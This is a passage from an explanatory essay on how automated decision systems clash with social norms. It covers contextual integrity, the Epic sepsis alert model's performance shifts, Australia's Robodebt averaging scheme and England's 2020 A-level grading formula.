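Norms also change, sometimes within a single episode of repeated interaction, according to research that Wynn and colleagues cite. A group may also openly disagree about what its norm is. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) stress in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that fairness is contested in this way, and that legislation, court cases and advocacy keep redefining it. A programmer who writes one definition of fairness into code takes a side in the dispute, usually without the public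 process that a change in the law would require.

### Contextual integrity

The most developed account of how a norm depends on its setting is contextual integrity, a theory about personal information by Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that gathering and passing on information should fit the context and obey that context's norms. On this view, privacy is different from secrecy. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, but would lose some if the doctor told the patient's employer.

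Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, lists five parameters that a complete norm must specify: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, a legal duty or a sale.

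*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) gives the example of a buyer on an online marketplace whose home address other people ask for. The buyer is both sender and subject, and the type of information is always a home address. The transmission principle is that the buyer shares the address only when a delivery requires it.

| Recipient | Situation | Is the address needed? | Is this recipient entitled to it? | Proper to share? |
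|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another shopper | A discussion comparing laptops | No | No | No |
| A shopper who works for a courier firm | The same discussion | No | Only when arranging a delivery | No |
| The retailer's marketing team | After a purchase that needs delivery | Yes | No | No |
| The retailer's delivery team | After the same kind of purchase | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A filter that labels home addresses "sensitive" or "not sensitive" must treat all four requests alike, so it either blocks the delivery or gives marketing the address. The marketing request is the easiest to misjudge because the need is real and the only problem is who would receive the address.

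Sharing information can be improper even when the information isn't secret. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), which tests AI agents that operate a user's applications, describes a user who asks an agent to send the office supplies list to a colleague. The agent finds the supplies on a shopping list that also contains personal items, and sends those as well. Sending the same items to the user's family might be fine.

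Inference makes the theory harder to apply. Nissenbaum retells a story in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who confessed to him had admitted to a murder. Another guest then reveals that he was that person. Anyone who hears both remarks can identify the murderer, though neither remark is enough on its own. Similarly, the shop that mailed baby coupons used a customer's lotion purchases to derive a different type of information, with much stricter norms. Nissenbaum sees a still greater difficulty in raw data such as mouse clicks and GPS coordinates, which seem to have no meaning until somebody analyses them and so escape the norms altogether.

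The list of parameters may also be incomplete. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged adding a sixth, how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded. AI agents raise a different problem, because one instruction can lead an agent through many services and contexts at once. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) reports disagreement over whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for such systems.

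Nissenbaum favors established norms by default, but she allows a new practice to overturn them after a comparison of the interests affected, the ethical and political values at stake, and the purposes of the context. She did not mean the parameters to be a lookup table. Medical confidentiality, for example, serves health care because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. The same purpose can justify reporting an infectious disease to public health officials against the patient's wishes. A program can check whether a flow of information matches a stored norm, but deciding whether to change the norm requires an argument about the purpose of health care.

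### The portability trap

Programmers learn to write code that works anywhere, but a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues call the failure to see this the "portability trap". Machine learning makes the mistake easy because practitioners group problems by mathematical form. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no classifications, so the same algorithm appears to solve all three.

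The consequences of an error depend on its type and on where the system is used. If a CV screen wrongly passes an applicant, the employer wastes an interview, but if it wrongly rejects one, that person loses the chance of a job. In criminal justice, wrongly labelling somebody high-risk can keep them in jail. A balance between the two kinds of error that suits an employer may therefore be indefensible in a court.

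Selbst and colleagues object that engineers' methods for adapting a model to new surroundings represent a change of surroundings only as a distribution shift. Defendants in two towns could have the same characteristics and miss court hearings at the same rates. The distributions would be identical, so these methods would make no adjustment. Yet one town may accept jailing a parent who missed a hearing for lack of childcare, while the other finds it outrageous.

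The trap predates software. Selbst and colleagues cite the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich, who studied light bulbs and generators that French engineers developed and that failed in West Africa. The engineers had assumed different electrical standards and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity.

Avoiding the trap costs money, because a tool that incorporates the assumptions of one court system is not portable, and other court systems need their own. Some tools surely are portable. A program that detects duplicate invoices, for example, probably needs little social adjustment between one firm and another. But a tool's code doesn't show whether it is portable.

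### The case for explicit rules

There are good reasons for decision systems to have fixed rules rather than leave more to judgement. People can plan around fixed rules. Schauer describes a driver with a pickup truck, a family and a picnic who sees the "No Vehicles in the Park" sign and turns around. Someone who is refused a benefit can use the written rule to show that the office misapplied it. An auditor can read the rule, as the doctors on the pneumonia project could read the asthma weight in their simpler model.

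*When is automated decision making legitimate?* traces bureaucracy partly to a wish to restrain subjective and inconsistent officials. Drawing on Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, the chapter distinguishes two kinds of arbitrariness. A decision can be arbitrary because like cases get different results, perhaps depending on the day or the official. It can also be arbitrary because its basis makes no sense, even if applied consistently, as when a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Fixed rules prevent inconsistency but not senseless criteria, though they at least make those criteria visible.

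A system that makes its own exceptions may do so inconsistently and without accountability. For example, benefits software might excuse one late form because of a family illness but reject another that gives the same reason in different words. Neither claimant could find out why. A judge who makes an exception normally has to give reasons, and a higher court can reverse the decision.

Even judges are inconsistent about making exceptions to rules that produce bad results. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the statute on wills contained no such exception. Schauer notes that in numerous other cases, courts have allowed people who were in some way responsible for a death to inherit. He therefore rejects Hart's claim that rules must always be open to new exceptions. A legal system may choose to accept some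 bad results so that judges, bureaucrats and police officers cannot rewrite rules according to their own, possibly mistaken, idea of the best outcome. The US Supreme Court accepted such a result when it enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" literally, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st.

Sileno and colleagues defend explicit norms on engineering grounds. They propose keeping norms in separate components that check a planner's output, so that if one part of the system proposes fishing with bombs, another part that accounts for longer-term consequences rejects it. This keeps the norms readable, but someone still has to think of each norm before it can be included.

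Schauer's argument about who should have the power to make exceptions is persuasive for tax, benefits and court deadlines, where people rely on the text and a wrong exception is hard to spot. It is weaker where nobody present has that power. Rules written for people usually leave some slack, because the people who apply them can overlook a harmless breach. That slack disappears when software applies the same text.

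Strictly obeying a written rule can itself violate a social norm. Trade unions use this deliberately in a work-to-rule, when staff follow every written instruction and the service slows drastically. Or suppose the traffic code forbids crossing a solid line, and an ambulance with its siren on comes up behind a car that could make room only by crossing it. A driver who stays put has obeyed the code, but everyone else in the queue would think badly of them. Regulators could add an exception for ambulances, but they would then need to consider a private car taking someone with a heart attack to hospital, whose driver has only a horn to signal the emergency.

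## What happened to hospital alert systems when patients and hospitals changed?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of US hospitals run software that continuously checks patients for it. The software turns a bedside judgement into a fixed rule by alerting a nurse or doctor when a patient's risk score reaches a set number. Researchers have studied one such product, the Epic Sepsis Model, before and after COVID-19 arrived and in many different hospitals.

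### What an alert means

Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. Karandeep Singh, who headed the University of Michigan hospital's committee on clinical AI, explains the score in the university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* as the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis in the next six hours. The hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more. Its operations committee chose that threshold from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

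Taken at face value, a score of 6 means that a patient has a 94% chance of being fine for the next six hours. A hospital that sets its alert threshold at 6 will therefore get many false alerts even if every score is accurate. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alerts, but the hospital would miss more cases.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* gives the results for 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019, before COVID-19:

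| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of the 6,971 patients it flagged, 843 had or developed sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. Singh points out in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have had to check eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

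Both figures depend on the threshold, but a third measure, the AUROC (called the AUC in the pneumonia project), does not. Researchers calculate it by plotting the share of sepsis patients flagged against the share of other patients flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen sepsis patient above a randomly chosen patient without sepsis, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a model with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts, especially if the condition is rare.

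Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Singh traced the gap to the definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset from when a clinician intervened.

That choice of date matters because the model's inputs included antibiotics. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order itself can raise the score and trigger an alert about what the doctor already suspects. Kamran and colleagues tested for this in 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. The AUROC was 0.87 with all scores up to discharge, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 with only those from before anyone had ordered a relevant test or treatment. The model also had less data that early. As with the asthma patients, the model had learned partly from the hospital's own behaviour, so a change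 in when doctors order tests could change the scores of patients who are no sicker.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting far too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, to find out whether alerts had increased. They used a threshold of 6, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case.

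| Week | Patients per day | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose 43% while the number of patients fell 35%.

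Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts came from hospitals cancelling elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of 14%, so the drop in patients can account for less than half of the increase. The 410 additional alerts per day must have come from a change in the patients who were there or in their records, because removing patients doesn't add alerts.

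The weekly figures fit this account. Most of the fall in patient numbers came in the first two weeks, when alerts rose only 13%. Over the next three weeks patient numbers hardly changed, but alerts rose by another 44%, presumably as COVID-19 patients filled the beds.

Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study does not show whether the additional alerts were wrong. Some may have been correct, because COVID-19 patients were often extremely ill. An increase in sick patients on a ward is a covariate shift if the same fever and heart rate still indicate the same risk of sepsis. It is a concept shift if they now indicate a different risk because the fever usually comes from a virus.

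*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy et al., 2021) favours the second explanation. It calls the Michigan alerts spurious and says the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". Singh co-authored both papers, but the alert counts don't support so strong a claim, since they would look much the same under either kind of shift.

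The changed circumstances affected how a hospital should respond to a score of 6, whether or not they affected what the score meant. Wong, Cao and colleagues note that many hospitals designed their response to a sepsis alert around bacterial infection, so even a correct alert could have led staff to the wrong routine. Hospitals short of nurses may also be unable to act on 43% more alerts, however good the alerts are.

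Michigan's shutdown was not permanent. The hospital was using the model for alerts again before it moved to Epic's second version.

### Different hospitals

Even without a pandemic, an alert system can perform poorly at one hospital because its patients differ from those at other hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The first version of the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to identify in patients who are already very sick.

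Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). For each health system, they found the threshold score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

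| Health system | AUROC | Score that caught 60% of cases | Encounters with sepsis | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 1.8% | 20% |

The new version was better than the old one at every site and every threshold. But a threshold chosen at one hospital could work poorly at another. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch well under 60% of cases at Michigan, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would give Emory's nurses many more alerts.

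The model had its best AUROC at MetroHealth, but its positive predictive value was lower there than in Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. Per 10,000 encounters, the model would correctly flag about 110 and wrongly flag about 400 at MetroHealth, compared with about 380 correct flags and over 1,100 wrong ones in Oregon.

All four systems had already tried the obvious remedy of tuning the model to their own patients, and these differences remained. Tuning also makes thresholds harder to compare, since a score of 30 may not mean the same thing in two models with different parameters. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not determine how well an untuned copy would have performed.

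The researchers suggest several reasons for the variation. The model is probably better at spotting infections that patients already have on arrival than those that develop during a long stay, and the two sites with the lowest AUROCs were specialist centres with many long stays. Laboratory speed may also contribute, because the model can't score a patient reliably in the first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that first hour with no blood count available, compared with 10% at Emory. The researchers excluded these patients, whom the software couldn't usefully help, from the figures in the table.

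### Muting the alerts

Hospitals that get too many alerts sometimes mute further alerts about a patient for several hours after the first one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this kind of muting to reduce the burden on staff, though they note that it can't make the alerts more accurate.

Changes in patients and hospitals may make alert systems less accurate. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals near Boston, where the second version of the sepsis model was running but staff did not see its scores. Judged by each patient's highest score, the model had an AUROC of 0.86 and produced six false alerts for every true one. They then went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. By this measure, which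 is closer to a nurse's experience, the model had an AUROC of 0.62 and produced 24 false alerts for every true one.

In a simulation that muted further alerts for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. This is probably because patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, which then mutes later alerts closer to the onset.

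The hospitals had not tuned this copy of the model, and tuning would probably help. The eight-hour window is also strict, since an alert nine hours before onset counts as false even though a good nurse might have used it. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a hospital chooses a model for its published accuracy and then changes how the alerts reach staff.

### Which expectation do too many alerts breach?

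These studies are strong evidence that changed circumstances alter how an alert system performs and how much work it creates, but weak evidence that the system violates a social norm. The researchers counted alerts and sepsis cases, and did not ask nurses what they felt entitled to expect from the software. Singh recalls that Michigan's nurses found the number of alerts "untenable", which is certainly a complaint about workload but not necessarily about a broken norm.

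The best-known harm from too many alerts is alert fatigue, in which staff become so used to alarms that they stop responding. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, lists 98 reported alarm incidents between January 2009 and June 2012 in *Alarm system safety* (2013). Of these, 80 ended in a patient's death. Those alarms came from bedside equipment such as heart monitors. For sepsis alerts, much of the evidence comes from staff's reports about themselves. Hijjawi and Ssentongo's *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (2026) surveyed trainee doctors about a different, rule-based alert at a Pennsylvania hospital. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 62.5% complained of fatigue. Among the 67 who found the hospital's sepsis tools unhelpful in some way, three quarters objected that the alert went off for patients who clearly didn't have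 sepsis. Only 92 of 673 trainees responded, and annoyed trainees may have been more likely to do so.

Hospital staff plausibly expect one another not to interrupt a busy colleague without good reason. They would object if a junior doctor called nurses to one patient in five every day and was usually wrong, but they would forgive a doctor whose calls were usually right. Nobody measured whether the alerts of spring 2020 were right, so we can't tell whether they broke this norm.

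There is also no agreed limit on how many false alarms are acceptable. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value of 60% might be a reasonable compromise, far above anything either version of Epic's model achieved in these studies. But the medical profession expects hospitals to look for sepsis, and the 2026 international guideline, summarised by Guideline Central (2026), recommends screening acutely ill, high-risk patients. Some alerts do seem to help. NIHR ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports 14% lower hospital mortality among patients whom a British system flagged. Epic also cites studies in which its model improved outcomes. A hospital that switches off its alerts to spare its nurses may therefore be criticised as well.

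The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) require hospitals to consider which alarms add needlessly to fatigue and to decide who may turn them off, but this requirement may not cover alerts from IT systems. When the commission introduced an earlier version in 2013, it said such alerts generally fell outside the rule.

The breach is easier to see when an alert comes with an order. Nurses expect to attend to the sickest patients first. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy nevertheless requires staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. (Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that decisions remain with care teams.)

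There is also evidence that a different tool, Sepsis Watch, disturbed norms at Duke University's hospital. Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* found that the hospital's rapid response nurses had to mediate between professional ranks to make the tool work. A summary of a related talk, Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, describes how the nurses used their knowledge of doctors' schedules and moods to repair breakages of "social norms, expectations, and contexts". The disturbance came from the software's arrival, without any drop in its accuracy.

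The clearest case comes from Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. His hospital's system flagged a newly arrived woman for sepsis, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart saw that she was a dialysis patient, whose kidneys might not cope. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, and he refused. A doctor overheard and ordered a different treatment. According to Scientific American, it was a drug to raise her blood pressure, but Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) describes a slow infusion of fluid.

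The alert may well have been accurate, since it is unclear from either account whether the woman had sepsis. But like the surgeon who drew blood in the street, she was an exception to a sensible rule, and anyone at the bedside could see the catheter below her collarbone. A nurse who acts on such a fact still risks being punished. National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, is campaigning to protect members from discipline when they disregard automated advice.

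## What happened when governments automated debt collection and exam grades?

Governments often apply a rule to people no official has met, using whatever records they already hold, whereas a nurse who doubts a sepsis alert can look at the patient. Australia used such a rule to find overpaid welfare benefits between 2015 and 2019, and England used one to grade school leavers in summer 2020. Both rules were short, fixed formulas without machine learning, and both governments eventually withdrew many of the resulting decisions.

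### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings for each fortnight, because each fortnight's benefit depends on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office has annual figures for people's wages. In 2015 the Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, began comparing the reported earnings with the tax office's figures in a scheme that became known as Robodebt.

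According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigation of people involved in the scheme, the department divided a person's annual wages by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight. When this average exceeded what the person had reported, the department inferred that they had under-reported and owed money back.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses the job and lives on a benefit for the second half. They correctly report no earnings while on the benefit. Their wages for the year come to A$26,000, so averaging shows A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 (real benefit rules are more complicated), the system calculates an overpayment of

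0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$400 a fortnight

Over 13 fortnights on the benefit, that makes a debt of A$5,200. The person owes nothing.

The table compares this person with two others who also earned A$26,000 and claimed the benefit for the second half of the year.

| Work pattern | Real earnings per fortnight on benefit | Reported earnings | Calculated debt | True debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time for half the year, then no work | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,200 | A$0 |
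| Part-time all year, reported honestly | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$0 |
| Part-time all year, not reported | A$1,000 | A$0 | A$5,200 | A$5,200 |

The honest person in the first row and the under-reporter in the last row have the same inputs, A$26,000 for the year and nothing reported. A yearly total doesn't show when the money came in, so better arithmetic couldn't have told them apart. Somebody had to look at payslips or ask the employer.

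### Silence as proof

The department left that work to recipients. It asked them to show they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they failed to. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which whoever claims a debt has to prove it. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, people could need payslips from jobs they had left five or more years earlier.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2015 pilot with 2,600 welfare recipients, in which about 60% did not respond to attempts to contact them. Officials had assumed a much lower non-response rate when they costed the scheme.

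Deanna Amato, a local government employee, was one of the people who didn't reply. Victoria Legal Aid, which took her case to court, says in its *Explainer* (2019) that Centrelink had been sending letters to her old address. Centrelink calculated a debt of A$2,754, added a penalty and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt. After she sued, the government recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. In November 2019 the government conceded that the averaged debt, the 10% penalty and the seizure of the refund were all unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

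The department's published figures did little to identify such cases. About 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 resulted in a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. But a review could end in a debt simply because the person had not answered, so the 80% could also include false debts.

### Refunds and compensation

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. In November 2019 it stopped raising debts based solely on averages, and it later cancelled the debts calculated from averages and refunded what people had paid.

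In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department raised debts against them. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the commission found that these deaths prompted at most reviews of individual cases, and no review of the whole scheme.

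The first class action settlement paid about A$112 million in 2022. Two of the people affected then tried to reopen it, arguing that the royal commission had uncovered evidence their lawyers had never seen. The Federal Court approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists A$475 million in additional compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The law firm running the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028.

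About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The payments average A$3,800 each before the litigation funder's commission. AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The original plan had projected savings of about A$1 billion.

The settlement covers some people who did owe the money. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed A$350 to A$1,000 for people who, when their debts were properly recalculated, owed at least as much as the government had recovered, if they could show that the original demand had caused them some other loss or injury. The government had still demanded money from them without proper evidence. The proposed terms include no admission of liability, so they don't establish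 that this was a legal wrong. But most people would think badly of a landlord or a shopkeeper who collected debts this way, even if some of the debts proved to be real.

### England's grades without exams

A-levels are the exams that most English students heading for university take at about 18. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of COVID-19. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to oversee the award of grades anyway and, as far as possible, to keep the national spread of results close to that of earlier years.

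For each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each student would have got, and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. The teachers' grades were generous. About 38% were an A or A* (the top grade), compared with about 25% of exam grades in 2019. Ofqual kept the rankings but replaced most of the teachers' grades with the results of a formula, which it set out in an interim report on the day students got their results:

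P = (1 − r)C + r(C + q − p)

This simplifies to P = C + r(q − p). P is the share of a school's students who should get a particular grade in a subject, and C is the share who got it there in recent years. The other terms adjust for the ability of this year's class. Ofqual used national data and students' results in GCSEs, the exams English students take at 16, to predict the share who would get the grade. This prediction is q for the current class and p for the earlier ones. The term r is the share of current students whom Ofqual could match to their GCSE results.

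Suppose 20% of a school's history students used to get an A or better. Their GCSEs had predicted 25%, and those of this year's class predict 35%. If Ofqual has everyone's GCSE results, then P = 20 + (35 − 25) = 30%. In a class of 20, the six students whom the teachers ranked highest get at least an A. If Ofqual can match only half the class, P falls to 25% and only five do. (A later step adjusted grade boundaries to bring the national totals into line.)

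The student ranked seventh misses an A however good her work is. If nobody at a school had recently earned an A*, the formula could not award one unless the new class had stronger GCSE results than earlier classes. A student ranked at the bottom could fail because someone at the school had failed in most years.

A school's past results are a poor guide to the grades of a class of four, so Ofqual treated small classes differently. Its measure of class size combined that year's entries with those of earlier years. If the result was five or fewer, students received their teachers' grades. If it was between five and 15, Ofqual combined the teachers' grades with the formula's, and above 15 it used the formula's alone. This was statistically sensible, but it meant that teachers' grades, which were more generous, counted mainly in small classes, and these are more common in private schools. The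 share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by about 2 points in state comprehensives. The rule for small classes probably explains part of that gap.

Students received their results on 13 August. The process had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades (35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three) and raised about 2%. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) mentions one student, Josiah Elleston-Burrell, whose university place was in doubt as a result. After four days of protests, the government gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

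### Stable results or one's own work

Ofqual had a serious argument for its approach. A sudden rise in grades is unfair to those who sat exams the year before, because universities and employers compare applicants from different years. Teachers' grades are also unfair within a year, because students with strict teachers lose out to those with optimistic ones. The formula worked quite well by the measure the minister had set. A and A* grades rose from about 25% to about 28% of the total, far less than if Ofqual had accepted the teachers' grades.

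But students expected a grade to depend on their own work. Except in small classes, that work affected the calculation only through their teacher's ranking and their GCSE results, which Ofqual pooled with those of their classmates. Even a bad exam grade is based on answers the student wrote. People would be outraged by a teacher who gave a good essay a C because pupils at that school usually get Cs, so the formula violated a norm by the test used earlier for machines. The people responsible for the formula faced the sanctions, and Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, resigned that month.

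The reversal made the grades less accurate but brought them closer to the norm. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, which made the results much less comparable with those of earlier years, though most of the public found them more acceptable. Teachers' grades were still estimates of results in an exam that nobody had sat, but someone who knew the student's work had chosen them.

### Assumptions, circumstances and warnings

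Ofqual's formula rested on a much better assumption than Robodebt's. A large school's results in a subject usually resemble those of the year before, so Ofqual's assumption was reasonable for schools, though not for each of their students. Robodebt's assumption was bad from the start. In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but averaging was still a poor basis for demanding an exact sum.

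Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who analysed the scheme for the royal commission, explains on the website Austaxpolicy that averaging assumed stable earnings throughout the year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time jobs, and especially for students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. People also tend to claim income support just after their income has dropped, so the department was applying the assumption to the people it was least likely to fit.

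Only England faced a sudden external change, when the pandemic took away the exam scripts that had been the main direct evidence of each student's work. In Australia, people had always moved in and out of jobs, but the department changed how it used averaging. Before Robodebt, officials had used it fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other evidence. The royal commission considered averaging legitimate where, for example, the recipient confirmed having had a regular income. Under Robodebt, averaging became the default for people who had confirmed nothing. The formula left out the timing of earnings, much as the invented pricing system left out emergencies, and nobody now supplied that information separately.

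Australian officials received several warnings about the scheme. In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaged debts might not be lawful. The Department of Human Services then removed any explicit mention of averaging from the proposal, and ministers approved a version stating that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and wrote to the head of the department in January 2017. The royal commission concluded that around that time the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme.

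Instead, officials defended the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. It found that another, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while his department and Social Services were preparing the proposal. It judged that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but that four others, including the former minister Scott Morrison, had not.

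The warnings in England concerned fairness rather than legality, and they came late. In July 2020 a parliamentary committee urged Ofqual to publish its model immediately so that others could examine it, but Ofqual waited until results day. Scotland had also adjusted teachers' grades using schools' past results, and its government reversed the reductions on 11 August after a week of protests. Two days before results day, ministers in England promised that students could use mock exam results in appeals, and went ahead with the model's grades.

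England's government reversed its decision on A-level grades after four days, while Robodebt continued for almost three years after criticism became intense. The difference was probably partly due to how people learned of the decisions. A-level students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers had expected. Robodebt letters reached people separately, and many recipients must have wondered whether they had made a mistake years before.

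### Policy failure or system failure?

One could object that these were not system failures, because the software did what officials asked of it. Robodebt's history strongly supports this objection. Staff ran a manual version from July 2015, a year before the online system was fully operating, and it had already dramatically increased the use of averaging. In 2017 the department required a manual step before the system calculated a debt by averaging, but this did not make the debts lawful. In England, a minister had chosen stable national exam results as the goal.

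Justice Bernard Murphy took a similar view when he approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021. In The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021), he describes "a massive failure of public administration" and says that a blunder is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission, which had more evidence, later found that officials had deliberately concealed the legal problem.

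Raji and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that policymakers and critics of AI too readily assume deployed systems work, and so debate their ethics before checking whether they do. They classified failures from 283 incidents, and their first category is impossible tasks, which no system could perform. Calculating fortnightly wages from only a yearly total seems to belong there. Anyone could have found this defect by testing the formula, whatever the minister's motives, and the department's 2014 comparison had in effect done so.

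In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that a decision system in use is itself a policy intervention, because it changes how an institution makes decisions, so system and policy are not alternatives. They argue that its builders should therefore judge it by its effects on decisions and outcomes as well as by its predictions. They also recommend comparing it with what the institution would have done without it, which they call the "bureaucratic counterfactual", a term from earlier work.

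Robodebt is most naturally compared with the older practice, in which officials used averaging sparingly and looked for other evidence. The plan called for 866,857 reviews, and checking that many cases properly would have taken far more staff time. Averaging and automation made the reviews cheap enough for the government to promise large savings, so it makes little sense to treat the policy as sound and the calculation as a technical detail. In England, the alternative to the formula was to accept teachers' inflated grades, and compared with that, the formula had a real benefit as well as a real drawback.

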